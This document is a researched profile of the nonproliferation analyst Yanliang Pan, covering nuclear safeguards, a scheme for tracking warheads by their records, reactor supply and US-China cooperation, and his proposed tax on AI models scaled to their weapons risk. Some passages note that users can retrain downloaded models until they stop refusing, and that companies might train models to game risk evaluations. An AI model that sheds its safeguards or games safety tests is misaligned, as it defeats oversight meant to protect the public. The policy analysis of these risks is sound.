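# Yanliang Pan's work on nuclear governance and the verification of AI agreements

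## Yanliang Pan's education, posts and field

Yanliang Pan is a research associate at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS), a research and training center in Monterey, California, that works to limit the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He studies the nuclear industries of Russia and China, the trade in reactors and fuel, and the effects of artificial intelligence on nuclear security. He and 26 others wrote a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, on how states could check one another's compliance with AI agreements.

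A nuclear specialist is a reasonable fit in that company, because states have long practice at verifying agreements on nuclear material and missiles. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as any process by which the parties to an agreement assess whether the others are complying. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from case studies of nuclear, chemical, biological and export-control arrangements, covering the purpose, powers and governance of each and the occasions when states broke the rules. In 2023 OpenAI also suggested an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants.

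There is no record of how Pan came to join the Oxford project. Harack and colleagues state that every author contributed ideas or writing, that authors are listed roughly from largest contribution to smallest, and that an author need not agree with every claim. Pan is listed eighth. Harack and colleagues do not identify who wrote which passages, so his share of the text is unknown.

### Degrees and posts

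Pan has a BSc/MA in Eurasian, Russian and East European studies from Georgetown University in Washington, according to the staff page of the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS). The page also lists a second master's, on nonproliferation and terrorism, from the Middlebury Institute in Monterey, the graduate school of international studies to which CNS belongs. Georgetown's student profile, *Yanliang Pan ’22*, instead gives his undergraduate major as regional studies, with a focus on East Asia and the post-Soviet space. The Eurasian title most likely refers to his Georgetown master's, and "’22" to the year he expected to finish it.

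Pan's research at Georgetown dealt with Russia's relations with the United States and China and with Russian domestic politics, media and youth. He planned to work in Russia after graduating, in research or journalism. The Georgetown profile contains nothing about nuclear issues. His earliest traceable publication, which fits that plan, was an article for the Carnegie Moscow Center, a think tank, on how Russia and China should manage migration after the pandemic. Georgetown publicised it in *Yanliang Pan (’22) Publishes Article on Post-Pandemic Russia-China Relations with Carnegie Moscow* (2022). He therefore came to the nuclear field as a student of the two countries and their political language, and acquired specialist training afterwards or at least separately.

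He next appears in a dated source on 21 November 2023, when the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023) called him a research assistant in an overview of its work on AI. By April 2025 he was a research associate, according to the author note to an article he wrote for the magazine *Arms Control Today* with Daihan Cheng, then a master's student at Middlebury. Neither CNS nor Georgetown gives a date for his Middlebury degree or his arrival at the center, and no public CV has come to light that supplies those dates or shows an earlier job. He may have started at CNS while still a student in Monterey, but that is a guess based on the center's location there.

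Pan's title in late 2026 also takes some inference. The most recent dated source is the March-April issue of *The Foreign Service Journal*, where he is again listed as a research associate alongside his article on U.S.-China nuclear diplomacy, Pan (2026). The undated CNS staff page agrees. On 29 July 2026, the former Los Alamos director Siegfried Hecker mentioned a forthcoming CNS report by Pan, the center's director William Potter and himself in a footnote to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026). What is evidently the same report, *Partners in Rivalry*, now heads *Yanliang Pan Articles*, the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' running list of his work. So Pan had a major publication with the center after July, and probably the same post, though no dated source confirms his title for the last months of the year.

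Besides doing research, Pan coordinates the center's engagement with Chinese counterparts on nuclear nonproliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. CNS does not name the counterparts or describe the meetings. This role explains why organisers ask him to speak about Chinese policy, as they did for an online panel in August 2025 on nuclear risk and the war in Ukraine. In *Nuclear Weapons, Ukraine, and Great-Power Competition*, the moderator, Kuo, asked him what Beijing now considers a sufficient arsenal. Pan answered, but first said that he could not match the expertise of Zhao Tong, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in interpreting Chinese nuclear doctrine. That was fair, since Pan works more on reactors, fuel and trade than on warheads and strategy.

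Outside Monterey, he appears as an author rather than an employee. The Carnegie Endowment's *Yanliang Pan* page introduces him as a researcher at CNS and mentions no Carnegie appointment, although it is listed under "Experts". Yefremov (2025), in *Nuclear Safety and Security for Ukraine Amid Us-China Rivalry*, a policy comment written after the August panel, also describes him as being at CNS.

Pan was an outside contributor to the Oxford verification report, not an Oxford researcher. Ten of its 27 authors list the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative as an affiliation, five of them together with a second institution. Pan lists only CNS, and no other author lists it. None of his biographies from CNS, Carnegie or the journals he writes for includes an Oxford appointment.

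### The center in Monterey

William Potter founded CNS and still directed it in 2023. The center also has an office in Washington. It has no official powers, such as the power to inspect a plant or demand a document, and works through research, teaching and conversation with people who do.

Much of the research is open-source intelligence, or analysis of public material such as satellite images, trade records and publications. A team under Jeffrey Lewis, who directs the center's East Asia program, follows nuclear developments abroad largely through commercial satellite imagery. Outsiders use the results; for example, *Tracking the DF Express*, the Federation of American Scientists' guide to studying China's nuclear forces from public data, recommends the center's report on how the Chinese missile force is organised.

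In a typical CNS course, which Middlebury announced in May 2009, thirty graduate students and professionals spent a week studying safeguards policy and information analysis. CNS designed the program with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a U.S. nuclear weapons laboratory. At about the same time, the center brought American and Russian high school students together to present research on nuclear disarmament. The projects CNS can take on depend on outside funding, as it acknowledged in 2023 when it described its plans for AI. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, for instance, supported *Generative AI and WMD Nonproliferation* (Bajema, 2024), a CNS primer for diplomats.

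### Did Pan "turn to AI"?

The CNS staff page presents Pan's AI research as part of his work in the nuclear field, defining it as the intersection between AI and "the nuclear agenda across safety, security, nonproliferation, research, and education". The same sentence gives some support for describing him as a nuclear analyst who turned to AI, since it puts the Russian and Chinese nuclear industries in the past ("has focused") and AI in the present ("ongoing research").

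The dates do not fit a turn to AI either. In the oldest dated record of him at CNS, the overview of November 2023, he is already working on AI, with one project on China's approach to governing it and another comparing how China, Russia and the United States develop and use generative AI. An article about AI would naturally leave out his other work, so it cannot show that AI came first, but his interest in AI is about as old as his documented career at CNS. Both projects also look like the work of someone with regional training, who reads what Moscow and Beijing publish and compares it. His main publications of 2026 still include a history of U.S.-China nuclear cooperation that has little about AI, and his author note in *The Foreign Service Journal* lists nuclear energy, supply and cooperation before "emerging technology issues".

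Pan's move into AI followed, or at least accompanied, a move by his employer. The 2023 overview names eleven people with work on AI or closely related technology, on topics ranging from the effect of machine learning on nuclear decision-making to the risk that AI design tools could help someone make a toxin. They did not all draw the same lesson from nuclear history. Ian Stewart, who runs the Washington office, had compared the debate on regulating AI with the growth of nonproliferation regimes and concluded that the IAEA was not the best model for reducing the risks. Potter has since taken up the subject too. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue that the leading AI laboratories can now alter global security faster than states and international organisations can write rules.

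### The treaty, the agency and two kinds of checking

Nonproliferation, the word in the center's name and in Pan's Middlebury degree, means keeping weapons of mass destruction from spreading to states and groups that do not have them. The main treaty for nuclear weapons is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Five states that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may join as nuclear-weapon states, and they commit to negotiating towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let inspectors confirm that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, the treaty recognises their right to civil nuclear technology. China did not join until 9 March 1992, as Hecker recounts.

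The inspectors come from the IAEA, which is older than the treaty. It grew out of President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953. According to Hecker, Eisenhower feared that nuclear power would spread without regulation and that weapons would spread with it, and he thought it safer to share the technology under strict rules. The agency opened in Vienna in 1957, and China joined in 1984. It helps countries use nuclear technology and publishes guidance on safety and security. It also applies safeguards, which are the inspections, accounting and monitoring it uses to check that civil nuclear material is not going into weapons.

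The IAEA cannot force anyone to comply. If inspectors find a violation, the agency's governing board can report the state to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action. Yefremov describes how this limited the agency at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russian forces seized in 2022. The IAEA could visit, report on dangers and keep attention on the site, but it depended on Russia's cooperation.

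Safeguards work largely like an audit. Take a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium, a material that can go back into reactors or into bombs. The operator declares what the plant held at the start of a period, what came in and what went out. Inspectors check the declarations and measure what is there at the end:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

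Suppose the plant opened the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, received 900 and shipped 850, so it should hold 150. If the inspectors measure 147, three kilograms are unaccounted for. The gap may come from measurement error or plutonium stuck in pipes, or someone may have taken the material. The IAEA treats eight kilograms as roughly the amount with which a state might make a first bomb. Seals and cameras monitor the plant between inspections. In their *Arms Control Today* article, *Unleashing AI for Peace*, Pan and Cheng (2025) report that the agency thinks software could speed up the review of camera footage.

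Arms control starts from a different situation, in which the parties openly own weapons, have agreed to limit or scrap some of them, and want to know whether the other side has kept to the agreed number. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2022), a Washington think tank, describes arms control as agreements by which states control the development, production, fielding or use of certain weapons. Safeguards and the checking of arms limits are both verification under the broad definition that Harack and colleagues use, but the people who carry them out look for different things.

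The standard example is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which Harack and colleagues cite as an agreement that better ways of verifying missiles helped make possible. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They exchanged lists of their missiles and where they were kept, and verified the destruction themselves, without an international agency. Each sent officers to the other's bases to count the missiles and watch crews burn, crush or blow them up. Each also kept a permanent watch at the gates of one plant on the other's territory, a working missile factory in the Soviet Union and a former one in the United States. By 1991 they had eliminated almost 2,700 missiles.

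China's case shows that safeguards on civil nuclear plants do little to help verify limits on weapons. As a nuclear-weapon state, China has no duty under the NPT to open its civil plants, and the safeguards it accepts there are voluntary, as Pan notes in his history of the relationship. If the IAEA accounts for all the nuclear material at a Chinese power station, that gives no information about the arsenal, which Kuo, citing open-source estimates, put at about 600 warheads in early 2025. No treaty limits that number, so foreign inspectors have no declared ceiling to check.

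Even the 1987 treaty gave inspectors no right to examine nuclear warheads, the hardest objects to verify. Each side could remove a missile's warhead and keep it before destroying the missile. Missiles are large, and officers can count them without learning much about how they work. But to confirm that an object is a real warhead, an inspector needs some measurement of what is inside, and a warhead's design is among the most closely held secrets a state has.

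## Pan's research on nuclear verification, energy and U.S.-China cooperation

In December 2024 Pan and six co-authors proposed a way to verify warhead numbers largely without such measurements. Inspectors would follow each warhead's records and the trucks, cranes and railcars that move it (Pomper, Moon et al., 2024). CNS did the work under contract to the U.S. State Department and published it as Occasional Paper 64, *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail*.

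Pan is the last of the seven authors. In the foreword, Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the New START treaty with Russia for the United States, counts him among the project's younger "cryptographic and nuclear experts", along with Neil Perry and Daniil Zhukov. Perry and Zhukov later published their own protocol, which suggests that they did most of the cryptography and that Pan worked more on the nuclear side.

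Earlier U.S.-Russian treaties mostly limited missiles, bombers and submarines. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, point out that this left the warheads of shorter-range weapons outside formal verification. Russia has more of these warheads than the United States, so Washington has long wanted to limit warheads directly. But warheads are small and mobile, and satellites cannot tell them apart. Gottemoeller notes that the U.S. Air Force and Navy would also have to accept at their own bases any close inspections Washington demanded of Russia.

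### Tracking a warhead by its records

Pomper and colleagues start from the way armed forces already handle nuclear weapons. Warheads are kept at a small number of guarded sites, travel only on approved routes, and need certified lifting gear, special vehicles, guards and climate control. They call this a closed system. Each government would begin by declaring its sites, permitted routes and equipment. The START treaty set a precedent by allowing mobile intercontinental missiles only at declared facilities or in transit between them.

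Each warhead would then have a "passport", a record that starts when the producer hands the warhead to the defence ministry and ends when the ministry hands it over for disassembly. Each entry gives the date, time, place and operation, the warhead's status and main components, and an identifier for the escort. Both countries already hold these data in their inventory systems. A rebuilt warhead counts as a new one.

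Neither side would want to exchange complete passports, because a full maintenance history could give away how long a warhead lasts and how reliable it is. The host would send a hash instead. A hash function turns data of any length into a short code. Anyone with the same data can recompute the code, but in practice nobody can work back from the code to the data, or find different data that produce the same code. In outline:

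commitment = hash(record + secret random number)

Cryptographers usually add the random number because an observer could otherwise guess likely dates and sites and test each guess against the code. The host sends the code and keeps the record. Later, the observers pick a code and issue a "data challenge". The host reveals the entry behind it, with whatever they need to recompute the code, and they compare the result with the original. They would see only data that is no longer current, probably at least 30 days old, so that nobody could use it to target a convoy. Russia accepted a delay of that length for shipment data when the United States was helping it secure its warheads.

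A matching code proves that the host has not changed its account since sending the code, but not that the account was true, so the scheme also needs sensors. Attaching them to warheads would break safety and security rules, so they would go on vehicles, lifting gear, doors and gates. They would not transmit data. A motion sensor in a sealed box would log a truck's route without GPS, and inspectors would read the log when the truck was parked and empty. Pomper and colleagues found a commercial route logger for about $50, so equipping 2,000 trucks would cost around $100,000, not counting the work needed to make the devices hard to tamper with.

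Suppose a crew moves a warhead from a truck to a train. The passport records the transfer of custody. The truck's logger should show the route to the railhead, the door seal should show that the door was opened at the right time, and the sensors on the forklift and railcar should show the lift and the loading. A cheat would have to falsify all these records consistently, or omit the move from all of them and hope nobody noticed the gap.

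The two sides could make the comparison by revealing both sets of data, but this would give away a good deal of information. Pomper and colleagues therefore suggest a zk-SNARK (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge), a short mathematical proof that someone holds data with certain properties, which does not disclose the data. The host would prove that its records match the codes it has sent and obey agreed rules. One such rule could be that every departure from a site has a matching gate opening and a later arrival at another declared site. CNS demonstrated such a tool on passport data in December 2022, but the extension to sensor data was still a proposal.

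### What the scheme leaves open

Pomper and colleagues do not promise to catch every violation. They want a high probability of detecting a significant one, which they describe as U.S. policy since the 1970s. Repetition helps the inspectors. If each illicit movement carries a chance *p* of detection, then over *n* movements

chance of at least one detection = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each movement carries a 5 percent chance of detection, a cheat is more likely than not to be caught after 14 movements, and the chance rises to about 90 percent after 45. The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent, but a state that had found a reliable way to defeat a seal could use it repeatedly. The authors accept that no sensor is completely tamper-proof.

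A warhead that never enters the system is a harder case. Pomper and colleagues argue that a state would need a second set of factories, vehicles and guards, which satellites or inspections of suspect sites would probably find. They also suggest putting sensors at conventional weapons depots. This is a good answer for newly built warheads but a weaker one for old warheads that a state leaves off its first declaration, because the state only has to keep those hidden, guarded and in working order.

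A passport also doesn't prove that the object it describes is a warhead. Under a treaty that required dismantlement, a state could send a dummy to the disassembly plant and keep the real weapon. The paper lists optional neutron and cosmic-ray detectors that could show whether a truck is carrying a warhead, and more advanced ones that could identify its type. The more such a detector can distinguish, the closer it comes to revealing the weapon's design, so verification again conflicts with secrecy. The Oxford report faces a similar problem with secret computations.

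New START's expiry has left another gap in the work of Pomper and colleagues, who largely set aside warheads mounted on deployed long-range missiles because the treaty already had procedures for them. Russia had suspended its participation by the time they wrote, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor (Perry World House, 2026, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*). Pomper and colleagues think their measures could extend to deployed warheads. Any new agreement would now have to include measures of that kind.

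It would probably have to include China, where the evidence is thinner. The authors know Russian storage sites from U.S. security assistance between 1995 and 2013. They believe China runs a similar closed system, but qualify this with "to the best of our knowledge". Their evidence that China keeps good inventory records comes from technical exchanges over a nuclear security training center. Pan defends this sort of contact in his later work on China.

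### Reactors, fuel and dependence

Pan's work on nuclear supply includes two short articles. *Kazakhstan's Nuclear Future Depends on More Than a Referendum* appeared in Carnegie Politika, the Carnegie Endowment's outlet on Russia and Eurasia, and an article on reactors for AI appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies lists both without dates, below Occasional Paper 64. The list appears to run from newest to oldest, so both probably came out before 16 December 2024. The Kazakhstan article most likely dates from autumn 2024, because the country voted on nuclear power on 6 October. The reactor article is lower in the list and is probably a little older.

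Pan advises Kazakhstan to concentrate on "meaningful localization" if it wants a successful civil nuclear industry. Localization means having domestic companies and staff do part of the work on a plant that a foreign vendor supplies. Kazakhstan mines more uranium than any other country but has had no working power reactor since 1999. In 2025 it chose Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, to lead the construction of its first large plant. Kazakhstan could do a high share of the work by providing concrete and site labour, yet still rely on the vendor for fuel, spare parts and repairs for sixty years. Pan presumably uses the word "meaningful" to exclude that outcome.

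A country that buys a reactor may also depend on the vendor for fuel, because reactors take fuel assemblies made to a particular design and at first the vendor may be the only company that makes them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends that Western companies keep up their technical knowledge of Russian and Chinese fuel assemblies, so that they could expand production in a crisis and weaken the suppliers' leverage. Westinghouse, the U.S. reactor company, already makes fuel for Ukraine's Soviet-designed plants. A buyer country can also reduce the risk by learning to make assemblies, but one with only one or two plants may struggle to justify the cost of a fuel factory. Enriching its own uranium would make a country less dependent on its supplier, but would also create a proliferation risk, because the same technology can make material for bombs.

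In the *Bulletin* article *Nuclear energy could power the AI boom—but only if proliferation risks are minimized*, Pan considers the same tension from the supplier's side, arguing that the United States should prioritise support for companies that have minimised the proliferation risks of their prospective technology. These risks vary considerably by design. Most reactors today burn uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, while many of the new designs need between 5 and 20 percent, which is closer to weapons grade. Some new designs rely on plutonium separated by reprocessing. Others use liquid fuel that circulates, so inspectors cannot count it as they would solid assemblies. A company can change such features fairly cheaply while a reactor is still being designed, so it makes sense to attach the condition to early support.

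The obvious objection to Pan's proposal is that if stricter conditions slowed American companies down, foreign buyers might turn to suppliers who ask for less. Rosatom and its Chinese counterparts together have more than 60 gigawatts of reactors on order, according to the Carnegie Endowment, or roughly sixty large units. Most are domestic, but Russia plans to build a significant share of its new reactors abroad. Pan wrote in 2026 that the U.S. industry urgently needs to become more competitive. His proposal concerns which companies get support rather than how much the government spends, so it need not shrink the industry, but it would add costs if the safest design turned out not to be the cheapest.

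### Half a century of cooperation with China

In his *Foreign Service Journal* article, Pan argues that nuclear cooperation between the United States and China served both countries for nearly fifty years and that the United States would benefit from cautiously reviving it. His argument is historical, and its strength depends on what the United States gained from each episode of cooperation.

Scientific exchange came first. In November 1972, nine months after President Nixon's visit to Beijing, the physicist Zhang Wenyu visited the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center. Its director, Wolfgang Panofsky, later helped China design a particle accelerator. By Hecker's count, about five scientific delegations a year travelled in each direction between 1972 and 1977, and the number of exchanges tripled in 1979, when the two governments signed a science agreement. The work was civilian, but some of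 the people involved also worked in the weapons programs. Yang Fujia, a nuclear physicist who visited Los Alamos in 1978, later arranged for American weapons scientists and intelligence staff to see nearly all of China's nuclear weapon facilities. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, walked through the tunnels at the Lop Nur test site and took rock samples home. According to Pan, what the visitors learned about the tunnels' geology and depth helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese tests more precisely, which is his best evidence that both countries benefited.

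The United States began helping China build a nuclear safety regulator in 1981, and in 1984 the U.S. Department of Energy began assisting with nuclear security and safeguards. By the late 1980s Chinese specialists were spending months or years at the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the national laboratories. Some later took senior posts in China and introduced American practices. Pan credits this help, and the prospect of nuclear trade, with drawing China into the NPT and the export control groups.

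Pan's causal claim is plausible but hard to prove. An agreement on civil nuclear trade went to Congress in 1985. Congress suspended nuclear cooperation after the Tiananmen killings of 1989, China joined the NPT in 1992, and the agreement did not take effect until 1998. Beijing may have joined the NPT partly to win back access to American technology, which would support Pan's claim. It may also have had other reasons, since France joined in the same year and China was trying to end its diplomatic isolation.

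In the 1990s Hecker, as director of Los Alamos, led exchanges between the American and Chinese weapons laboratories. The Americans offered their expertise in accounting for nuclear material and monitoring arms control agreements. Pan argues that a nuclear-armed rival that loses track of its plutonium is a danger to everyone, so the United States is safer if China guards its material well. The exchanges ended around the end of the decade, amid accusations that China had stolen American warhead designs.

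Export controls are the clearest case of the United States using nuclear trade as leverage. In 1996 it emerged that the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation had sold ring magnets to Pakistan without authorisation. These magnets are used in the bearings of centrifuges that enrich uranium. The United States made stronger Chinese export controls a condition of nuclear trade, and American experts then advised on the rules and trained people to enforce them. Trade followed, and in 2006 the U.S. government endorsed the sale of Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor and its technology to China. Westinghouse had failed to sell the design elsewhere. Builders of the two AP1000 units in Georgia later drew on lessons from the Chinese projects, and China now operates more AP1000s than the United States does.

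The United States heavily restricted nuclear exports to China in 2018, ending a plan by TerraPower, Bill Gates's reactor company, to build its first unit there. Pan finds it ironic that Beijing now threatens to cut rare earth supplies to the United States using an export control system it built in the 1990s under American pressure and with American help. He means this as a reminder of a forgotten partnership, though a critic could equally call it a warning that a partner may later use such help against the United States.

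*Partners in Rivalry*, Pan's report with Hecker and Potter, covers the civil side of this history in more depth. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies describes its subject as cooperation in nuclear science, energy and governance, and Hecker calls it an extensive history of cooperation in civilian nuclear power. It complements Hecker's own essay, which focuses on science and security. There he disputes the belief that China's weapons program succeeded mainly through imitation and "grand theft". China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, before the exchanges began, which shows that it could develop weapons without American help. The early tests do not settle later accusations about more modern warheads, and they are not evidence about reactors.

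### The charge of theft and diversion

The reactor charges led to the 2018 restrictions. Ford (2019) set out the government's case in *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China*, a speech he gave as the U.S. assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation. In 2014 U.S. prosecutors charged Chinese military hackers with breaking into Westinghouse's systems and taking AP1000 design specifications and the company's plans for negotiating with a Chinese buyer. In 2016 they indicted China General Nuclear, another state company, and the engineer Allen Ho over the recruitment of American experts. Ho pleaded guilty to helping develop nuclear material abroad without authorisation and went to prison. The company had not responded to the indictment when Ford spoke.

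Ford also argued that, under a policy called military-civil fusion, the Chinese armed forces can use any technology that reaches China, including technology bought legally. Chinese state media reported that the policy became a national strategy in March 2014, according to testimony in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Nuclear Forces* (2021). Ford was most worried about reactors for submarines, aircraft carriers and floating power plants. He rated China's submarine reactors as decades behind NATO's, which means that civil technology could help a great deal. He also cited published research in which Chinese naval institutes used American and other Western technology in their reactor work.

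Pan himself describes the hacking and the indictment, and he lists the fears about naval reactors and about civil plants being used to make weapons material. He replies that the hackers were at work while Westinghouse was negotiating a legal transfer, and that China acquired the American technology in its reactors through formal collaboration. An account only of theft therefore leaves out most of what happened, including American gains in safety, trade and access. He suggests that future cooperation focus on technologies that have limited military value and are not yet commercial, so companies have fewer secrets to lose.

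This is a reasonable answer on theft but a weaker one on diversion, because a technology can be far from the market and close to military use. Small reactors were among Ford's main worries. Pan's article includes another example, the molten-salt reactor, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences researched jointly with Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In November 2025 the academy announced that its prototype had converted thorium into uranium. Uranium made from thorium can be used in reactors or bombs. Pan's proposal therefore relies almost entirely on its test of military value to prevent diversion, and someone would have to apply that test to each project.

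Ford and Pan disagree less than their tone suggests. As Ford stressed, the 2018 policy did not forbid all dealings with China, and Pan wants a narrower partnership than the old one. They differ mainly over what the United States loses by not working with China. Some contact continued after the restrictions began. In *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, Hecker and Brandt (2026) describe joint work by American universities and laboratories with Chinese agencies from 2014 to 2020. Official engagement on nuclear security has since broken down, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), a nonprofit in Washington. In July 2026, NTI brought experts from both countries together for unofficial talks at the nuclear security center outside Beijing that the two governments had opened ten years earlier.

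## Pan's proposals on AI and weapons of mass destruction

In his article on reactors for AI, Pan wanted the U.S. government to favour companies that had reduced the proliferation risks of their designs. In April 2025 he and Daihan Cheng applied a similar idea to AI companies, proposing that governments tax AI models according to how much they could help someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and reward companies that help prevent such weapons from being made or used.

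Pan and Cheng wrote shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a large language model, a program that is trained on huge amounts of text and can answer questions and write code. It performed close to the best American models and cost far less to train. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters, run it and modify it. When people use a model on a company's servers, the company can refuse dangerous requests, keep records and close accounts. Once someone has downloaded a model, the company no longer sees the questions, and the user can retrain the model until it stops refusing. They conclude that nobody can reliably detect misuse of such models or enforce safety rules on them.

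The point holds for downloaded models, but Pan and Cheng exaggerate how easy these models are to run. The full DeepSeek model of early 2025 had 671 billion parameters and needed a server with several high-end chips, and the versions that fit on a home computer were much weaker. The need for such hardware would hinder a lone amateur more than a group with money.

Pan and Cheng then argue that controls modelled on arms verification or IAEA safeguards are no longer sufficient, citing OpenAI's 2023 proposal as an example. Safeguards rely on states to declare their nuclear material, but a terrorist group would not declare a file it had copied. The IAEA also has no mandate to monitor AI models and cannot revise its guidance as fast as the technology changes. But Pan and Cheng accept that inspections may still work for activities that governments control, so their argument need not conflict with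 verifying AI agreements between states.

They take their alternative from climate policy. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are neither producer nor buyer of a product, and the usual example is pollution. If a factory does not pay for the damage its smoke causes, it has little reason to install a filter. Pan and Cheng argue that an AI company likewise earns money from a more capable model while the public bears any added risk of an attack. In the standard economic remedy, the government charges the producer for the expected damage:

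tax = added probability of an attack × damage the attack would cause

### The tax, the offsets and the club

Under the plan, the tax on a model would depend on an evaluation of how much the model could contribute to CBRN risks. Both developers and users would pay it. Developers could reduce the tax by building in safety features or restricting access to the most dangerous models, and governments could spend the revenue on monitoring and stopping proliferation.

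An AI company could lower its bill further with offsets, much as a company in a carbon market can set a reforestation project against its own emissions. The AI company could pay for nonproliferation research and education, or build tools for the people who guard nuclear plants and screen exports.

Pan and Cheng give no rates, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that evaluators score models from 0 to 100 and that the tax is $500,000 a point:

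tax due = $500,000 × risk score − offset credit

A company runs a model on its own servers that scores 40, so it owes $20 million. It spends $4 million on safeguards, which reduce the score to 10 and the tax to $5 million. It then spends $1 million on software that helps customs officers recognise controlled equipment, for which the government takes $2 million off its tax. It now pays $3 million in tax on top of the $5 million it spent, for a total of $8 million instead of $20 million. A competitor installs the same safeguards but releases its model for download. Users can remove those safeguards, so the evaluators leave the model's score at 40. The competitor still owes $20 million, so the tax makes open release more expensive without banning it.

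The example also shows a weakness in the comparison with carbon. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so removing one tonne can offset the emission of another, but better customs software does not cancel a model's advice on growing a pathogen. Regulators would also have to decide whether a company would have made the contribution anyway. AI companies already support some of this work without a tax. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, supported *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, a report from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP). Research centers such as CNS could themselves receive offset money, which is a reason for someone else to set the credits.

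The club of responsible innovators is meant to deal with countries and companies that refuse to take part. Pan and Cheng borrow the idea from the economist William Nordhaus, who argued in 2015 that modest trade penalties on outsiders could hold a climate coalition together. Members of the AI club would get tax credits and free trade in semiconductor hardware. Companies that failed to take care would face moderate export controls, and countries that failed to take care would face tariffs. The penalties would work best on those that still depend on members for chips. DeepSeek, whose model prompted the proposal, built it while the United States was already restricting chip sales to China, so the threat of moderate controls would probably have had little effect on the company. A club without China would also leave DeepSeek out.

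Pan and Cheng's legal basis is UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, which binds all member states because the Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. It requires every state to have and enforce laws against non-state groups acquiring weapons of mass destruction, and against anyone who assists or finances them. Pan and Cheng want governments to affirm that this duty covers AI. The General Assembly would then appoint a group of government experts to define the externalities, study whether governments could price them, and protect developing countries' access to peaceful uses of AI.

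Resolution 1540 would help with part of this plan, because a government could cite it when restricting a model that gave real help to a weapons group. But the resolution does not create a tax or require states to adopt one. Each participating state would still have to legislate, and states would have to agree on a common rate, or developers could move to the state with the lowest one.

### Measuring the risk

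Pan and Cheng concede that the effects of AI on CBRN security are poorly understood and may be impossible to quantify precisely. They suggest that the expert group look for ways of "evaluating, if not quantifying" each model's contribution. An unquantified evaluation would be enough for a safety review, but setting a tax would require a figure for each model.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attack would cause $1 trillion in damage. If a model raises the probability of an attack by one in a million, the tax should be $1 million. If the increase is one in ten thousand, the tax should be $100 million. Evaluators have no record of past attacks with AI that would let them choose confidently between these probabilities. A government could instead sort models into a few risk bands and charge a fixed amount for each. This would be cruder but workable, as long as companies did not simply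 train their models to do well on the tests.

Economists since Martin Weitzman in 1974 have argued that a fixed limit is safer than a tax when regulators do not know what compliance will cost and harm rises steeply past some point. A model that could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus seems to be such a case. A rich company might pay the tax and release the model anyway. Pan and Cheng's tax makes more sense for less dangerous models, with a ban on releasing models as dangerous as this one.

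They expect that a moderate tax would not harm innovation, because DeepSeek's methods had already cut costs by as much as 96 percent. A small tax can still change behaviour if the safer version of a product costs little more than the dangerous one. It would have less effect on companies whose business depends on open release.

A tax is even harder to apply to models that people can download. A government can tax the developer at release, but afterwards there may be no sale to tax and no record of who has a copy. Someone else can retrain the model and make it more dangerous, and the original developer can neither prevent this nor withdraw the file. Pan and Cheng want to make developers responsible because developers know their models best and are most able to control access, yet their case for a new approach rests on models whose developers no longer control access. The proposal is therefore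 best understood as a charge on releasing a model, and it would do almost nothing about the DeepSeek model that people already had. If training keeps getting cheaper, as Pan and Cheng expect, governments will also have more developers to find and tax.

### What had changed by 2026

Pan and Cheng's evidence that AI could help with weapons came from 2023. OpenAI had found that GPT-4 could shorten searches for information that was public but hard to find, and in other tests language models had helped non-experts identify dangerous pathogens. By 2026 AI companies were more worried. According to an industry report cited in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026), an article Pan co-wrote, several leading companies had added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices develop chemical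 or biological weapons.

This supports Pan and Cheng's claim that companies impose a risk on the public, although failing to rule out a danger does not show that it exists. It supports their worry about open-weight models only by inference. The companies could add restrictions because they controlled access to their models. An equally capable open-weight model would presumably carry the same risk, and users who downloaded it could remove the restrictions.

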